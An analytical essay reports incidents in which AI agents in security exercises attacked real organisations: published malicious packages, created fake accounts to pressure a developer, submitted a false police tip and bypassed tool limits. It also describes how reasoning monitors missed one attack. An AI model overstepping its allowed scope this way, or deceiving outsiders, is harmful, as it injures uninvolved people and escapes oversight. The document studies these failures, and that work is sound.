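The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target, and each time it recognised that the company was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used what it obtained from one of them to get into a security company's systems. Early in the run it reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it later concluded that everything around it was staged. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's systems and stopped when it realised that they were real.

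At first Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because it believed the models had mistaken the real systems they attacked for part of the exercise. It withdrew this reading on 9 September, when it also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It now thought it should not have inferred what the models believed from what they had written. It identified biased reasoning, meaning the models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and recklessness, meaning they were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

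Some of the evidence came from experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through its original run with different information. When they made it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model had stopped in its original run but continued in most of the repeats, so its decision to stop now looked like luck. In July Anthropic had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better, partly because this model had stopped. The repeat runs remove much of the support for that suggestion.

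In the four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between agents, and no goal beyond the assigned task. The models broke in with basic techniques, so persistence seems to have mattered more than hacking skill. Each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Mythos 5 kept trying new approaches after several had failed. A weaker model would probably have got stuck earlier and done less damage.

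The July search found harmful intrusions in six runs, or about one in 23,500. Few of the other runs are likely to have presented the same temptation, so this rate probably understates how often a model does harm when tempted. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This is a real improvement in *p*, but the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

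Biased reasoning can also defeat oversight. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The error that led to the attack would therefore have helped it escape notice. New monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

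### The British case

The finding of no concealment doesn't cover a separate incident at Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute ran a similar exercise 122 times with several models, this time deliberately giving them internet access. It found that an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs.

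In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software developer's project and created fake accounts to press the developer to accept it. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. Mythos 5 was trying to deceive an outsider, but the fake accounts don't show that it was hiding anything from its testers.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the run again from just before the model submitted the malicious code. They added information to the model's summary of its earlier work, suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone. But when it simply continued its task, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 additions. When they also added a section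 headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Five other models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack, but its reasoning showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be part of the reason.

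### Ordinary websites

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic released on 9 October, lists cases in which Claude ran commands on a server it was not supposed to use, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and bypassed limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said that the cases it had found had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier attacks.

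In one case, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and sent in a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions banned actions such as logging in and making purchases but "did not rule out form submissions". The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, more than eleven weeks after it was sent. They then found it marked as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

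Fortune reports that Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make this less likely. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Removing that access gives the model fewer chances to do harm, whatever its disposition.

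Haiku's false tip took very little capability to write, and it caused the police little trouble because it got no further than their spam records. A more capable model with the same tendency might have written a tip that detectives spent a week investigating.

### Between the friend and the devil

Yudkowsky and Leitl argued in 2000 about a friend and a devil, but an agent can also be a careless friend. Like Leitl's powerless devil, a careless friend with no power isn't much of a danger. A kind doctor who seldom checks the name on a patient's chart will rarely do harm if all she can do is hand out aspirin, but she will kill people if she transplants hearts.

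The kind doctor's case differs from the hostile doctor's because capability can also make her more careful. A hostile agent does more harm when it makes fewer mistakes. A careless friend can fail less often while taking on more tasks and doing more harm with each failure, so the total harm depends on which changes faster. The kind doctor would also welcome a colleague who checked her charts.

Capability doesn't always make an agent more careful. Mythos 5 could give the right answer about the developer when asked, but it didn't act on that knowledge. More knowledge alone would not correct a failure like that.

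It is uncertain whether Mythos 5 counts as a careless friend. Anthropic uses "reckless" loosely for models that appear to ignore obvious or stated limits, and generally doesn't mean it to describe their inner reasoning. The attacks would also fit an agent that, like the hospital AI that took the drug for its solvent, cared about its task and was indifferent to strangers. One way to tell the two apart is to show the agent who will get hurt, because a careless friend should then stop, while an indifferent agent has no reason to.

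The results of this test are mixed. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and the research model stopped at least once after recognising that its target was real. In AISI's experiments, Mythos 5 ignored a lot of evidence about the developer and mostly stopped only when its notes told it not to attack. Stopping for that reason isn't good evidence of concern for the developer, since an indifferent agent that followed instructions would have stopped too.

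### When the net effect is positive

Counting only harm would make the safest agent one that did nothing. Capability also increases the good an agent does, as Yudkowsky's argument for efficiency implied, and the flaws that Mythos Preview can exploit are flaws that it can help people to repair. If each successful task is worth *b*, the agent's net value per day is

$$N\,[(1-p)\,b-p\,h].$$

The part in brackets is the value of an average task. If it is positive, more tasks do more good, and if it is negative, more tasks do more harm. It is positive when

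$$\frac{h}{b}<\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

An agent that fails 2 per cent of the time does more good than harm only if an average failure does less harm than 49 successes do good. With a failure rate of 0.5 per cent, the limit is 199 successes. In the invented example, the failure rate fell to a quarter while the harm per failure only tripled, so the newer agent does less harm per task, even though it does far more in total. If each success is worth 0.1, the company's net gain rises from 78 a day to 845. If each is worth only 0.01, both agents do more harm than good, and the newer one increases the daily loss from about 10 to about 50.

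These sums need a reliable figure for *h*, which is hard to get when disasters are rare. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the newer agent's failures does harm of a million instead of 3. The agent fails 50 times a day, so this happens about once in 200 days, and there is a 61 per cent chance that it won't happen in the first 100. Until it does, the average harm per failure appears to be 3, but it is actually about 103. With successes worth 0.1 each, the agent appears to produce a gain of 845 a day, but the expected result is a loss of about 4,155 a day.

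Anthropic's advice on Mythos Preview fits this calculation. The company thought the model's promise, especially for defending software, justified risks that seemed manageable, but it urged its partners not to use the model where a reckless act could do hard-to-reverse damage. Excluding such work gives up some of the benefit to avoid failures that could outweigh the rest of it.

The formula also adds up everyone's gains and losses, but the people who decide how much work to give an agent may count only their own. Neither the security company that Mythos 5 broke into nor the developer it tried to deceive had agreed to take part in a test. If outsiders bear most of the harm, an agent's users can benefit from giving it more work long after the net effect on everyone has become negative.
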